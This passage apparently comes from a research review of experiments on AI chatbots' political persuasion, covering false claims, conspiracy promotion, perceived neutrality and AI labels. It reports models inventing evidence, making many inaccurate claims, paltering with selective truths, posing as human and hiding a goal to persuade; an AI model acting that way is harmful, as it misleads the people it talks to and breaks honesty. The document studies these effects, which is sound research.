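- false claims: 27.8 × 0.38 = 10.6, up from 9.4 × 0.22 = 2.1

The most persuasive combination of model, prompt, training and personalisation shows the same pattern. It made 22.5 claims per conversation, of which 30.0% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% on average:

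- most persuasive combination: 22.5 × 0.300 = 6.8 false claims per conversation
- average: 5.6 × 0.160 = 0.9 false claims per conversation

In their preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues reported 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate, which makes about 6.6 false claims. The average of 0.9 is probably a little low, because the 16% figure behind it seems to give every conversation equal weight, however many claims it contained. If 19% of all claims were inaccurate, the average conversation contained about 1.1 false ones. On either estimate, the number of false claims rose six- or sevenfold, while the number of true ones roughly tripled.

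### Whether the false claims did the persuading

Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether claims have to be true to persuade by telling the larger Llama model to use fabricated information. Its share of inaccurate claims was 2.5 percentage points higher than with the ordinary information prompt, and it was 0.73 percentage points less persuasive, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the instruction hardly changed what the model did. Models given the information prompt in that study made about nine claims per conversation, and 2.5% of nine is about 0.2, so the conversations being compared differed by roughly one false claim in every five conversations. The experiment shows that permission to lie brought no large benefit, but it can't show how much a false claim affects persuasion.

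The researchers also compared all the conditions in each study, using the total number of claims and the number of inaccurate ones to predict persuasion. Once they had accounted for the total, the number of inaccurate claims did not detectably improve the prediction in any study.

A false claim may be just as persuasive as the true claim it replaces, but it doesn't seem to be more persuasive. For example, if two versions of an AI each make 20 claims, and two are false in one version and eight in the other, the analysis gives no reason to expect the second version to persuade more people.

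Two correlational results from the experiments with expert persuaders suggest that false claims can persuade people too. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that the number of accurate claims explained 75% of the variation in persuasive effect, compared with 89% for the total number of claims. If only true claims persuaded people, including the false ones should have made the prediction worse. Some of the gap may be due to measurement error, since an automated checker that misjudges some claims makes the count of accurate ones noisier. But when the researchers examined true and false claims separately, the two were also about equally associated with persuasion.

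### Whether people notice

Participants in the same experiments seemed largely unable to recognise false claims, which could have backfired if they had been noticed. After each conversation, participants rated whether their partner had "lied or made things up". This rating had a correlation of only 0.05 with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. Feeling that one had learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

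Participants were not told to look for errors, and someone who was about to vote or spend money might check more carefully. Still, the result makes it less likely that Grok-3 persuaded fewer people in the UK study because participants noticed its mistakes. It also means that a false claim is unlikely to make the persuader less effective during the conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues conclude that accuracy will depend mainly on the people who build and deploy these systems. In their experiments, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate.

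### Arguing for conspiracy theories

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) used conspiracy theories to test whether a model can persuade people of something false. Policy debates are a poor test of this because a proposal such as raising the pension age is neither true nor false. They first called their paper *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* and later retitled it *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*.

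Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rating their belief between 25 and 75 out of 100. Each then talked with an AI randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory. In three of the experiments, the instructions allowed the AI to invent evidence for whichever side it argued.

The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o that FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, had trained to stop refusing requests, and the second used the standard version. Both versions raised belief in conspiracy theories about as much as they lowered it, so arguing for the truth gave no detectable advantage on average. Very large changes in belief were more common, though, when the AI argued against the theory. OpenAI's ordinary safety training evidently did little to stop GPT-4o from promoting conspiracy theories.

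The fourth experiment compared four newer models with their normal safety settings. When the researchers told them to promote the theory, the results were:

| Model | Tried to promote the theory | False claims among those supporting it | Change in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4% | −14.0 |

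When they had to argue against the theory, Claude lowered belief by 17.1 points, Grok by 18.5 and Gemini by 25.3.

GPT-5.2 openly declined to promote the theory in 16% of conversations and argued against it instead in 62%, so people assigned to be misled by the model ended up believing the theory less. The other three models were of the same generation and mostly complied, so refusal comes from developers' choices rather than from greater capability.

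The table also gives no sign that more lying meant more persuasion. Claude made proportionally half as many false claims as Gemini and raised belief by more. The models differ in many other ways, so this is only suggestive, but it fits the UK results. (The percentages themselves are not comparable with the UK ones, because Costello, Pelrine and colleagues counted a claim as false only if it scored below 40.)

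Participants' opinions of the AI are harder to interpret because the paper presumably contains a mistake about them. According to the abstract, people found the AI more informative and collaborative when it promoted the theory, but an analysis that combined all four experiments reports higher ratings for the AI that argued against it.

### Corrections and sharing

Everyone whose AI had promoted a theory then received a correction. They were told that the AI might have used false information, then talked to a new copy of GPT-4o that had the full earlier conversation and rebutted the false claims in it one by one. Afterwards, they typically believed the theory less than they had before the first conversation. In the fourth experiment, people whose AI had argued against the theory also received a correction, but the effect of their earlier conversation persisted.

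This result is reassuring about the experiment's ethics, but it is less informative about ordinary life. The correction came within minutes, from a model with access to exactly what each person had heard. It was also a second persuasive conversation, so its success is unsurprising. Someone misled by a chatbot at home would usually get neither the warning nor the rebuttal.

In the fourth experiment, people also wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and rated out of 100 how likely they would be to share it. Nobody posted anything. The researchers counted people as willing to share if their rating was above 50.

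After an AI had argued against the theory, the proportion willing to share a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion willing to share a post opposing it rose by 22.2 points. Promoting the theory had a much smaller effect. Willingness to share a supporting post rose by 8.8 points with Claude and 8.5 with Grok, though neither increase was quite statistically significant, and there was no clear change with Gemini.

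When the model followed its instructions, arguing against a theory changed posts about three times as much as arguing for it. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues also report a 28-fold difference for the full sample, but that figure mostly reflects GPT-5.2 arguing against theories it was supposed to promote.

One proposed explanation is that people are more careful about what they say in public because sharing something false can damage their reputation. The difference in sharing was just as large among people whose own belief had not moved in the AI's direction, which supports this explanation. If it is right, a chatbot could make many people more inclined to believe a conspiracy theory without much effect on what they post.

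### Telling the model to be accurate

The third experiment repeated the second, except that GPT-4o's instructions no longer allowed it to invent evidence and required it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The AI that argued against the theory was as effective as before, lowering belief by 11.0 points, but the AI that argued for it raised belief by only 4.6 points, roughly a third of its earlier effect.

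There were two reasons for the drop. In 15% of the conversations, GPT-4o did not really argue for the theory. It often began to present accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief in these conversations fell by 14.4 points. In the other 85%, it did promote the theory but kept only 64% of the standard version's effect. Working back from the overall average, these conversations raised belief by about 7.8 points:

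0.85 × 7.8 − 0.15 × 14.4 ≈ 4.5

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues attribute the fall largely to the conversations in which the AI failed to promote the theory. By this arithmetic, however, about half of the fall came from those conversations and half from weaker arguments in the others.

The evidence has two weaknesses. Participants were not randomly assigned between the second and third experiments, and those in the third were on average 11 years younger. There was also no group without a persuasive conversation, so the figures are simple before-and-after changes. If belief would have fallen by 3.2 points anyway, for instance because describing a theory's flaws makes it less convincing, the truthful AI would have lowered and raised belief equally, by 7.8 points (11.0 − 3.2 and 4.6 + 3.2). Such a fall would not explain why promoting theories was so much less effective than in the second experiment,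 where people had described their doubts in the same way.

### What accuracy costs a persuader

These findings could mean that volume persuades people whether or not the claims are true, or that developers can require accuracy without making AI much less persuasive. Both can be right, because a persuader doesn't necessarily need false claims even if people can't spot them. A model arguing that the moon landings happened has plenty of true claims to choose from, so an instruction to be accurate doesn't weaken its case, whereas a model arguing that they were faked soon runs out of true claims.

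Most political positions are closer to the first case, since there are usually true things to say for each side. None of the UK conditions strictly required accuracy, so the effect of requiring it can only be estimated roughly. If the March 2025 GPT-4o had kept its 17.2 true claims and dropped its 10.6 false ones, it would have lost about 2 pp of its 15.4 pp effect at that model's gain of 0.19 pp per claim, or about 3 pp at the study's average of 0.30 pp. This estimate assumes that the claims themselves cause the persuasion, which is uncertain, but it suggests that requiring accuracy would make the model only modestly less persuasive.

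Getting a model to be accurate may be harder than accepting that drawback. The information prompt already specified high-quality facts, but accuracy still fell. The conspiracy experiment used a much stricter instruction, which a campaign that didn't care about accuracy would leave out.

### Misleading people with true claims

Even a strictly accurate model can mislead people through its selection of facts. In the first three conspiracy experiments, most of the AI's claims in favour of the theories were true. When Costello, Pelrine and colleagues looked only at the quarter of these conversations with the most accurate claims, belief in the theories still rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment, 11.5 in the second and 5.1 in the third. Some of the theories may also have had real evidence behind them. Participants chose their own, and one common choice, that COVID-19 came from a laboratory,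 remains disputed.

Paltering means using true statements to create a false impression. For example, a model could truthfully tell someone that a committee of the US Congress concluded in 1979 that President Kennedy was probably killed as the result of a conspiracy. But the committee relied heavily on a sound recording, and a panel of scientists later found that the recording did not support that conclusion. A model that leaves this out has said nothing false, so a system that checks one claim at a time would find no errors.

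The UK accuracy scores have the same limitation. A model arguing for net zero could score 100 on every claim without mentioning what a heat pump costs.

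## Perceived neutrality: what happens when people are told the model is biased

A person who cannot check a model's claims has to decide whether to trust the model. DiGiuseppe and Robison point out that researchers ran most LLM persuasion experiments before Americans linked chatbots with either party. Facts and well-aimed replies may have changed minds partly because people did not yet see the chatbot as a political opponent.

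Perceptions of AI as neutral could change. President Trump has called AI "woke" and in July 2025 issued an executive order against "woke AI" in the federal government. Some left-wing organisers have urged people to give up ChatGPT because of AI companies' political donations.

Two older ideas about persuasion suggest that telling people a model is biased would matter. Source credibility, which the psychologist Carl Hovland and his colleagues studied in the early 1950s, is how knowledgeable and honest an audience thinks a speaker is on a subject. Praise for a medicine is more convincing from a doctor than from the company that sells it. Motivated reasoning means judging evidence by whether it suits one's own side. A football fan may accept a penalty against the other team but find fault with the same decision against their own.

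The two ideas predict different behaviour. Someone who finds a source less credible can give its arguments less weight without any effort, while someone defending their own side has to make the effort to look for flaws and produce objections.

### Six misconceptions and four messages

DiGiuseppe and Robison ran their experiment with 2,144 Americans in December 2025 and January 2026. Everyone agreed at least moderately with one of six statements that, according to the researchers, mainstream academic economists reject:

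- the federal government should cut spending when money is short, as a household does
- rent control improves the amount and quality of affordable housing
- a job taken by an immigrant is one fewer for a US citizen
- trade deficits cost the country factories and jobs
- tax cuts pay for themselves
- buying American-made products makes the country wealthier

Of those who first took the survey, 93% held at least one of these views. The researchers chose statements that would not all suit the same party.

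GPT-4.1 then had three rounds to bring each person round to the economists' view. It knew only the question and the person's answer, and its instructions told it not to fabricate evidence. Before the conversation, the researchers randomly assigned people to one of four groups:

- **No message.** The control group saw only a waiting screen.
- **Undirected bias.** This message explained that no AI system can be perfectly neutral, but also that developers aim for balance and work to reduce bias.
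- **Light out-party bias cue.** Republicans read that ChatGPT had learned from a lot of left-leaning material and might be subtly biased against conservative positions. Democrats read the reverse.
- **Strong out-party bias cue.** This added facts about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Republicans read that he had once compared Trump to Hitler and had donated $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden, and saw him pictured with the Democratic politician Nancy Pelosi. Democrats read about his $1 million donation to Trump's inaugural fund and saw him with Trump at the White House.

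The donations and photographs were real, so the same man could plausibly appear as an opponent to either party.

### How much persuasion the messages removed

Agreement with the misconception fell in every group, but by less after the out-party cues:

| Message | Change in agreement (0–4 scale) | Reduction compared with no message |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.20 | |
| Light out-party cue | −0.93 | 23% |
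| Strong out-party cue | −0.86 | 28% |

The undirected message made no detectable difference. The estimated loss was 0.03 points, and its 95% confidence interval runs from a gain of about 0.15 to a loss of about 0.20, so the message could still have removed up to a sixth of the effect.

The two out-party cues differed by only 0.07 points, which could easily be due to chance. The paragraph about training data may therefore have produced most of the effect, with the material about Altman adding little.

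The cues also made people less likely to change their minds completely. In the control group, 34.4% of people ended up either not agreeing with the misconception at all or choosing the opposing statement, compared with 22.1% after the strong cue. This 36% reduction is somewhat larger than the 28% reduction on the scale.

The scoring may explain part of the gap. DiGiuseppe and Robison gave everyone who switched to the economists' statement a score of 0, whether they now supported it weakly or strongly. More people switched in the control group, so if many of them became strong supporters, the 28% is a little too low.

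### Arguing back

The researchers used the conversation transcripts to find out how the cues worked. People might write less if they were ignoring the model because they no longer found it credible, or they might dismiss its evidence or produce counterarguments if they were defending their side.

To measure argumentativeness across thousands of transcripts, DiGiuseppe and Robison had a smaller OpenAI model, GPT-5 mini, read two transcripts at a time and pick the one in which the person was more argumentative. They used comparisons instead of scores because a judge who gives one transcript a 6 may give a similar one a 7 an hour later. They drew 15 random partners for each transcript, and because each was also drawn as a partner for others, it appeared in about 30 comparisons. The model then judged dismissiveness in the same way.

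A Bradley–Terry model turns such comparisons into scores, much as chess ratings turn wins and losses into a ranking. If two transcripts have scores a and b, the chance that the judge picks the first is:

eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

Two transcripts with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning a comparison, and a one-point lead raises that chance to 73%. The program finds the scores that best fit all the comparisons, so a transcript that beats very argumentative ones scores higher than one that beats only mild ones. The researchers carried the uncertainty in these scores through to their final estimates.

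People who had read the strong cue wrote and argued more than the control group, and showed little sign of disengaging or becoming more dismissive. This fits motivated reasoning better than a quiet loss of credibility. It also suggests that the cue did not work by making people skim the model's replies, although the direct evidence is only that they did not type less.

It is less certain that the arguing protected participants' opinions. The researchers randomised the cue, so the cue caused the extra arguing, but people who are unconvinced for some other reason will also argue more. The light cue also removed nearly as much persuasion as the strong one, yet DiGiuseppe and Robison report more writing and arguing only for the strong cue. Some people may have given the model's arguments less weight without writing anything to show it.

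After the conversation, people who had read the strong cue rated the model 0.31 standard deviations less persuasive and were 0.20 standard deviations less willing to let ChatGPT challenge their opinions again. Outside an experiment, this reluctance could matter as much as the arguing, because people can choose not to use the chatbot.

### Who resisted

DiGiuseppe and Robison found that the cues worked about as well on weak partisans as on strong ones, and on people with little hostility to the other party as on those with a lot. Under motivated reasoning, the people most attached to their party should have reacted most strongly. Democrats reacted somewhat more than Republicans, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.40). The effect also did not clearly depend on whether the person's own party tends to hold the misconception, how much people said they knew about the topic,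 or how far they had trusted AI beforehand.

These null results are weaker evidence than the main finding, because comparing the cue's effect between two halves of a sample roughly doubles the standard error, here from 0.086 to about 0.17 points. If the strong cue had really reduced persuasion by 0.5 points among strong partisans and 0.2 among weak ones, an experiment of this size would have failed to detect that difference more often than not.

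Republicans in the control group were already more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against them. The cue raised suspicion in both parties, and the difference between them was no longer statistically significant. This suggests that years of complaints about "woke AI" had not stopped the cue from affecting Republicans.

### Whether neutrality is a reason that conversations persuade

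DiGiuseppe and Robison suggest that perceived neutrality contributes to persuasion, alongside interactivity, personalisation and information volume. Their experiment shows that attacking a model's neutrality makes it less persuasive. It gives weaker support to the claim that perceived neutrality helps explain why the conversations worked in the first place.

People who read that the model favoured their opponents still changed their opinions by 0.86 points, 72% as much as the control group. The 28% reduction is the average effect of reading the message, and not everyone who read it will have believed it. If only half of the readers changed their view of ChatGPT, and the message worked only by changing that view, the reduction among those people would have been about 56%.

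The experiment also lowered perceived neutrality but never clearly raised it. The undirected message came closest to raising it because it mentioned developers' efforts to be balanced, but it also included a warning, and the two may have cancelled each other out. That mix also makes the message a poor test of warnings in general. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, found that a blunter warning, which mentioned no party, roughly halved the change in people's opinions.

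A fifth group, told that ChatGPT was biased towards their own party, would have helped more, but the study didn't include one. If that message also made the model less persuasive, people would be reacting to the loss of neutrality itself. If it made the model more persuasive, people would be reacting to whether the model seems to favour their side, and a neutral chatbot would persuade them more than one biased against their party but less than one biased towards it. DiGiuseppe and Robison acknowledge the ambiguity by writing of "perceived neutrality (or perceived partisan alignment)".

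The experiment also didn't vary how many claims the model made, so it can't show whether suspicious people discount facts in particular. Suppose a model that gives many facts moves people 10 points and a model that gives few moves them 6. If telling people the model is biased reduced the first effect by 4 points and didn't change the second, people would be discounting the extra facts. If it reduced both effects by about a quarter, they would be discounting everything the model wrote.

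The conversations were also short, and all used one model, GPT-4.1. It was instructed to try to come across as human, even though participants had just learned that they would be talking to ChatGPT. This was rather odd for a study of source credibility, since anyone it fooled would have had less reason to apply the warning.

### Beliefs about objectivity that nobody manipulated

An earlier study instead tested whether people who already thought AI was objective were easier to persuade. For *Artificial Influence?*, Goel, Bergeron and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,690 Americans who held at least one false or unsupported belief, such as that widespread fraud had affected the 2020 presidential election. People in the treatment groups talked to GPT-4o for up to five rounds. Some knew they were talking to ChatGPT, while others believed they were talking to an expert or to another survey participant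 who disagreed with them.

The conversations made people less certain of their beliefs regardless of who they thought they were talking to, and 29% switched to the accurate alternative. Among those who knew they were talking to ChatGPT, people who considered AI objective or knowledgeable were not detectably easier to persuade.

The comparison between the labels challenges the neutrality hypothesis more strongly, because the researchers assigned the labels at random. If ChatGPT persuaded people because it seemed impartial, messages labelled as ChatGPT's should have persuaded them more than messages labelled as coming from a stranger who openly disagreed with them. They were not significantly more persuasive than the stranger's, while messages labelled as an expert's were. *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* (Goel, 2025) concludes that the content of the messages may matter more than who people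 think is delivering them, but adds that the messages' influence could weaken if public trust in AI declines.

This is compatible with the later experiment. Seeming neutral may make an ordinary chatbot only slightly more persuasive than an ordinary person, but the chatbot may still become much less persuasive if people see it as an opponent. Another survey participant probably did not seem like an opponent either, since someone can hold one different opinion without working for the other party. DiGiuseppe and Robison's objection to studies that only measure such beliefs applies to the result on objectivity, but not to the comparison between labels.

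People's general trust in AI seems to be separate from how much a particular conversation persuades them. The strong cue lowered trust by only 0.10 standard deviations. Orchinik and Rand found that the warning that halved persuasion did not significantly reduce trust. Conversely, in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, discrediting AI as a source lowered people's trust in it but did not clearly reduce the influence of a misleading article.

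### Chatbots that openly take a side

He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, found surprisingly little sign that a chatbot persuades people badly when it visibly belongs to the other political side. They built two fact-checking chatbots on GPT-5.1. One took a left-wing outlook and searched left-leaning outlets, and the other did the same on the right. Participants saw examples of the outlets, such as Mother Jones or Breitbart, and coloured badges marked each source as left or right. Most participants recognised which way each chatbot leaned.

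Across two studies, 705 Americans rated their trust in political headlines on a five-point scale, asked a chatbot about each one, and then rated their trust again. In the first study, 412 people used both chatbots. When the chatbot's verdict was correct, trust in true headlines rose by an average of 0.93 points and trust in false ones fell by 0.78.

A chatbot from the person's own side raised trust in true headlines slightly more than one from the other side, by a margin the researchers call negligible. For false headlines, the chatbot's perceived political distance from the person made no detectable difference. Distance mattered mainly when a true headline was unwelcome, where a chatbot that seemed politically distant raised trust less than one that seemed closer to the middle. For example, a Democrat reading good news for Republicans was less likely to believe it when a right-wing chatbot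 said it was true.

People also followed the chatbots when they were wrong. Trust in true headlines fell by 0.96 points when a chatbot called them false.

Several differences could reconcile these results with the 28% loss. People have usually only just read a headline, so they have less to defend than they did with the economic misconceptions, which they already believed. Both chatbots also had to cite fact-checkers such as Snopes where possible, which may have made a partisan verdict look better supported. An open list of sources may also seem more honest than a warning about hidden bias in training data.

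Both studies also lacked a neutral chatbot, so they could not have shown whether an obvious political slant weakened both chatbots equally. The fact-checking studies therefore test whether people prefer an ally to an opponent, while DiGiuseppe and Robison compared an opponent with a chatbot that most people had no strong opinion about.

Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, had GPT-4.1 present itself as a Democrat or a Republican to 1,983 Americans. It either agreed or disagreed with each participant's position on an issue the participant had chosen. The party it claimed changed how warmly people felt towards each side, but made no detectable difference to how far their own positions moved. The researchers were studying hostility between parties and did not set out to persuade anyone, so the result is only weak evidence about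 chatbots that try to persuade.

### Whether people see particular chatbots as partisan

How much this matters depends on what people think of the chatbots they use. In the largest study of perceived slant, the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had 10,007 Americans compare answers from 24 LLMs on 30 political topics. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views, according to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). They saw Google's Gemini models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. On 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business.

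In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall describes a later run with models released by late summer 2025. People again rated Gemini as neutral. They rated Grok as the most left-wing, although its owner, Elon Musk, regularly attacks "woke" AI. Republicans saw more left-wing slant than Democrats did, but Democrats also saw it in three of the five main models. People in both parties rated answers they considered unslanted as higher in quality.

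As the result for Grok shows, these ratings reveal little about a chatbot's reputation. In the first run, at least, the researchers removed the models' names, so people were judging the text. Someone who knows that Musk owns Grok may expect it to lean right and read the same answer differently. The bias cues worked on this kind of expectation, since people read them before the model wrote anything.

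Newer studies also test models' answers rather than their reputations. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 7,434 Americans to rate answers on 20 divisive issues without telling them which model had written them. On a scale from 0 to 1, average approval of GPT-5.4's ordinary answers was 0.72 among liberals and 0.60 among conservatives. Liberals also rated Claude, Gemini and Llama higher than conservatives did, while Grok's scores were nearly equal, at 0.61 and 0.60. In a Washington Post test from June 2026, reported in The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, GPT-5.5 gave only left-wing arguments in 80% of its answers, compared with 40% for Grok 4.3 and 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

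Stray and colleagues collected approval ratings for answers by GPT-5.4. When the model wrote from one side's perspective, approval was about 0.75 on that side and less than 0.5 on the other. When it gave each side a paragraph, approval was 0.68 among conservatives and 0.69 among liberals. A model that argues one side for a whole conversation is writing the first kind of answer, so trying to persuade may make it seem less neutral. People in the control group of the bias experiment had three rounds to notice this, and still moved by 1.20 points.

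Polls about AI's reputation usually ask about AI in general. In The Center Square's *Poll* (2026), 57% of American voters had little or no trust in AI to provide accurate and unbiased information. Republicans may be warming to AI more than Democrats are, which is unexpected given the complaints about left-wing bias. Axios (2026) reported that 44% of Republicans had become more positive about AI over the past year, compared with 35% of Democrats, and suggested that Trump's support for the technology may have reassured some of his voters.

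A chatbot that remembers its users may not have a single political reputation. In the last days before the November 2026 midterm elections, the Algorithms+Elections Project had 160 people ask their own ChatGPT accounts the same political questions with memory on and off (*What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, 2026). With memory on, the answers moved towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations. The shift was tiny, the analysis is preliminary, and ChatGPT almost never recommended a candidate. But Democrats in Hall's study saw less left-wing slant than Republicans did in the same answers, so a chatbot that leaned slightly towards each user could seem neutral to more of them than one that gave everyone the same answer.

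## AI labels, warnings and disclosed intent

The out-party cues in the economics experiment made ChatGPT look slanted and may also have made people suspect that someone wanted to influence them. Other researchers have changed such beliefs separately, by telling people that their conversation partner is a machine, that LLMs can mislead, or that the chatbot they are using has instructions to change their mind.

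Lawmakers have so far concentrated on whether people know they are talking to an AI. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure they do. A campaign's chatbot can comply with this rule without disclosing that it has instructions to persuade people.

### Knowing that it is a machine

Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found no sign that knowing they were talking to an AI changed how much people were persuaded. The 955 participants each held a conspiracy theory or some other belief that most experts reject. All of them had two rounds of conversation with GPT-4o, which argued against the belief, but some thought they were talking to an AI tool and others to an "expert". Confidence fell by about 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other beliefs,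 with no significant difference between the labels.

The disguise only partly worked. In comments at the end, 45% of people in the expert group clearly described a human and 21% suspected an AI, while the rest wrote too little to tell. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result.

Boissin and colleagues also report a Bayes factor of more than 500,000 in favour of no effect. A Bayes factor measures how much better one statistical model predicts the data than another. Here, the less favoured model had six extra terms, covering the label, a more human writing style and various combinations. Because every useless term counts against a model, the figure is much weaker evidence against a modest effect of the label alone.

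Labelling a fixed message as AI-generated makes little difference to how persuasive it is. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Participants were told that the message came from an expert AI model, that it came from a human policy expert, or nothing about its author. Their views moved by an average of 9.7 points. The difference between the AI label and no label was 0.1 points, and the 95% confidence interval excludes differences of more than about 2 points either way. Older participants, however, responded less well to the AI label than to the human one.

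In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Adrian Rauchfleisch and Andreas Jungherr tested a label in live conversations a week before Article 50 took effect. They had 1,500 UK adults each discuss one of 60 policies from the UK study with a version of GPT-5.6 that used that study's facts-and-evidence prompt. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points among people who saw no label and by 13.1 points among those who saw the EU's "AI generated" badge before the conversation and a banner throughout.

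Participants hardly needed the label to recognise that they were talking to an AI. In every group, between 98% and 99% said afterwards that they had talked to one, and 29.5% of those who had seen no label falsely remembered seeing one.

Labels can matter more when people don't already know what they are looking at. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, warning labels on social media posts with AI-generated images reduced belief in the posts' main claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations in two experiments. An image's value as evidence also depends on its origin. A photograph of a flooded street is evidence of a flood only if somebody took it there, whereas a good argument for flood barriers is just as good when a machine writes it.

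### Arguing with a person

*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people were easier to persuade when they thought they were talking to an AI. Participants discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed their partner was an AI and others believed it was another participant, but an LLM wrote all the replies and argued against each participant's initial view. Geoff Tomaino, a marketing researcher, published the full research with S. Jung in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*.

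People who thought they were talking to an AI disagreed less openly. They used fewer negations and fewer words such as "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own side. In pilot studies, people rated AI as less persuadable than humans, often because they thought it had no real opinions or had a fixed position. Tomaino suggests that people enjoy changing another person's mind but see little point in changing a machine's. Arguing also makes people think of more reasons for their original view, which makes it harder to change.

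Three further tests support this explanation. The AI label's advantage shrank when participants learned that the AI could be persuaded and when they had the goal of persuading their partner. It disappeared when they received a message they could not answer.

This is better evidence than the transcripts from the economics experiment that arguing protects opinions, because the researchers themselves changed people's reasons to argue. It isn't conclusive, because an AI that can be talked out of its position may also seem less sure of its facts. Tomaino's essay gives no effect sizes, so it is also unclear how much the label mattered.

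Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, expected an AI label to help for similar reasons but found the opposite. The final sample was 554 British and American people who had negative attitudes to COVID-19 vaccines and believed a conspiracy theory about the pandemic. Claude Sonnet 4 argued against the theory for three rounds, while the control group discussed the fire department. Some participants knew they were talking to an AI, while others believed they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. The researchers kept up this pretence with delays, spelling mistakes and office hours.

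Confidence in the theory fell by 7.1 points among people who knew they were talking to an AI and by 12.9 points among those who thought they were talking to a human. People also rated the AI as less neutral than the supposed human and as a greater threat to their freedom to decide.

The gap of 5.9 points is probably too large, because Ballot and colleagues removed 87 people who doubted that their partner was human. That left about 182 in the human group, and nobody left the AI group for a comparable reason. People who see through a deception may be harder to persuade than those who believe it. If those 87 had moved as far as people who knew about the AI, the average fall in the human group would have been:

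(182 × 12.9 + 87 × 7.1) / 269 = 11.0 points

The gap would then be 3.9 points. If they had not moved at all, it would be less than 2.

### Why the label studies disagree

The measured effect of an AI label depends on what it is compared with, and these studies compared it with very different people. Tomaino's participants thought the alternative was another participant who disagreed with them, which invites argument. The trainees and journalists in the COVID-19 experiment had background stories that gave them a harmless reason for the conversation, such as learning to discuss complicated topics. Ballot and colleagues acknowledge that these people may have seemed unusually neutral, rather than the AI unusually biased.

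The "expert" used by Boissin and colleagues is a different case, because people might argue more with a human but also give more weight to an expert, and the two effects could cancel out. Goel and colleagues' results fit this idea, since an expert label was more persuasive than a ChatGPT label, while a stranger label was not.

The subject probably matters too. When to exercise is a low-stakes choice, so people may be happy to listen to a machine about it. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people are warier of AI on health, where mistakes can do serious harm, and that attitudes to AI had become more cautious since the experiment by Boissin and colleagues. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes work by Ji and Zhang in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, although strong arguments partly offset this.

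Gallegos and colleagues may have found that AI labels made no difference because their participants read fixed messages and couldn't reply. If a label works only by discouraging people from arguing, it should have no effect in that format.

The findings on counterarguing are hard to fit into any single explanation. In the COVID-19 experiment, counterarguing did not differ clearly between the labels (p = .06), and the estimate leaned towards more counterarguing with the AI label. But Ballot and colleagues asked people whether they had looked for flaws or thought of disagreements, whereas Tomaino describes what people typed, which would miss any objections they did not write down.

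An average near zero is unsurprising, since there are effects in both directions. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* describes a meta-analysis by Huang and Wang of 121 experiments with 53,977 people. AI and human communicators were about equally good at changing attitudes, but AI was less effective at changing people's intentions.

### Showing people the chatbot's instructions

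Marian Friestad and Peter Wright's persuasion knowledge model (1994) gives one reason why a label might fail where a fuller disclosure succeeds. People learn from experience how others try to influence them, and use that knowledge to protect themselves once they recognise an attempt. A shopper told that only two sofas are left may hurry to buy one, or may recognise a sales tactic and go home to think about it. A disclosure should therefore help most when it reveals an intention people had not noticed.

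Rauchfleisch and Jungherr included a third group to test this. These people saw the same AI label and a statement that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion and hide that goal. They could read the instructions, including the policy the chatbot would defend and its strategy of presenting facts and expert opinions. During the conversation, a banner reminded them of the chatbot's purpose.

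Support for the policy rose by 6.3 points in this group, half as much as in the group with no disclosure. These are pre-post changes, so the disclosure may have removed more than half of the true persuasive effect.

This result would also be expected if a long list of facts persuades partly by looking like a strong case, because the list should impress people less once they know the chatbot was told to produce it. The chatbot had the same instructions in all three groups and could not tell which group a person was in. People who had seen the instructions wrote slightly more messages than those who had seen no disclosure (3.4 compared with 3.0), so they probably received at least as many facts, but they were persuaded half as much.

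People who had seen the instructions reported more counterarguing (looking for flaws, arguing silently and thinking of contrary information), by 0.49 points on a seven-point scale. They also felt more manipulated, but not detectably angrier. Awareness of the persuasion attempt rose by 0.71 points, the largest of these changes relative to how much people's answers varied.

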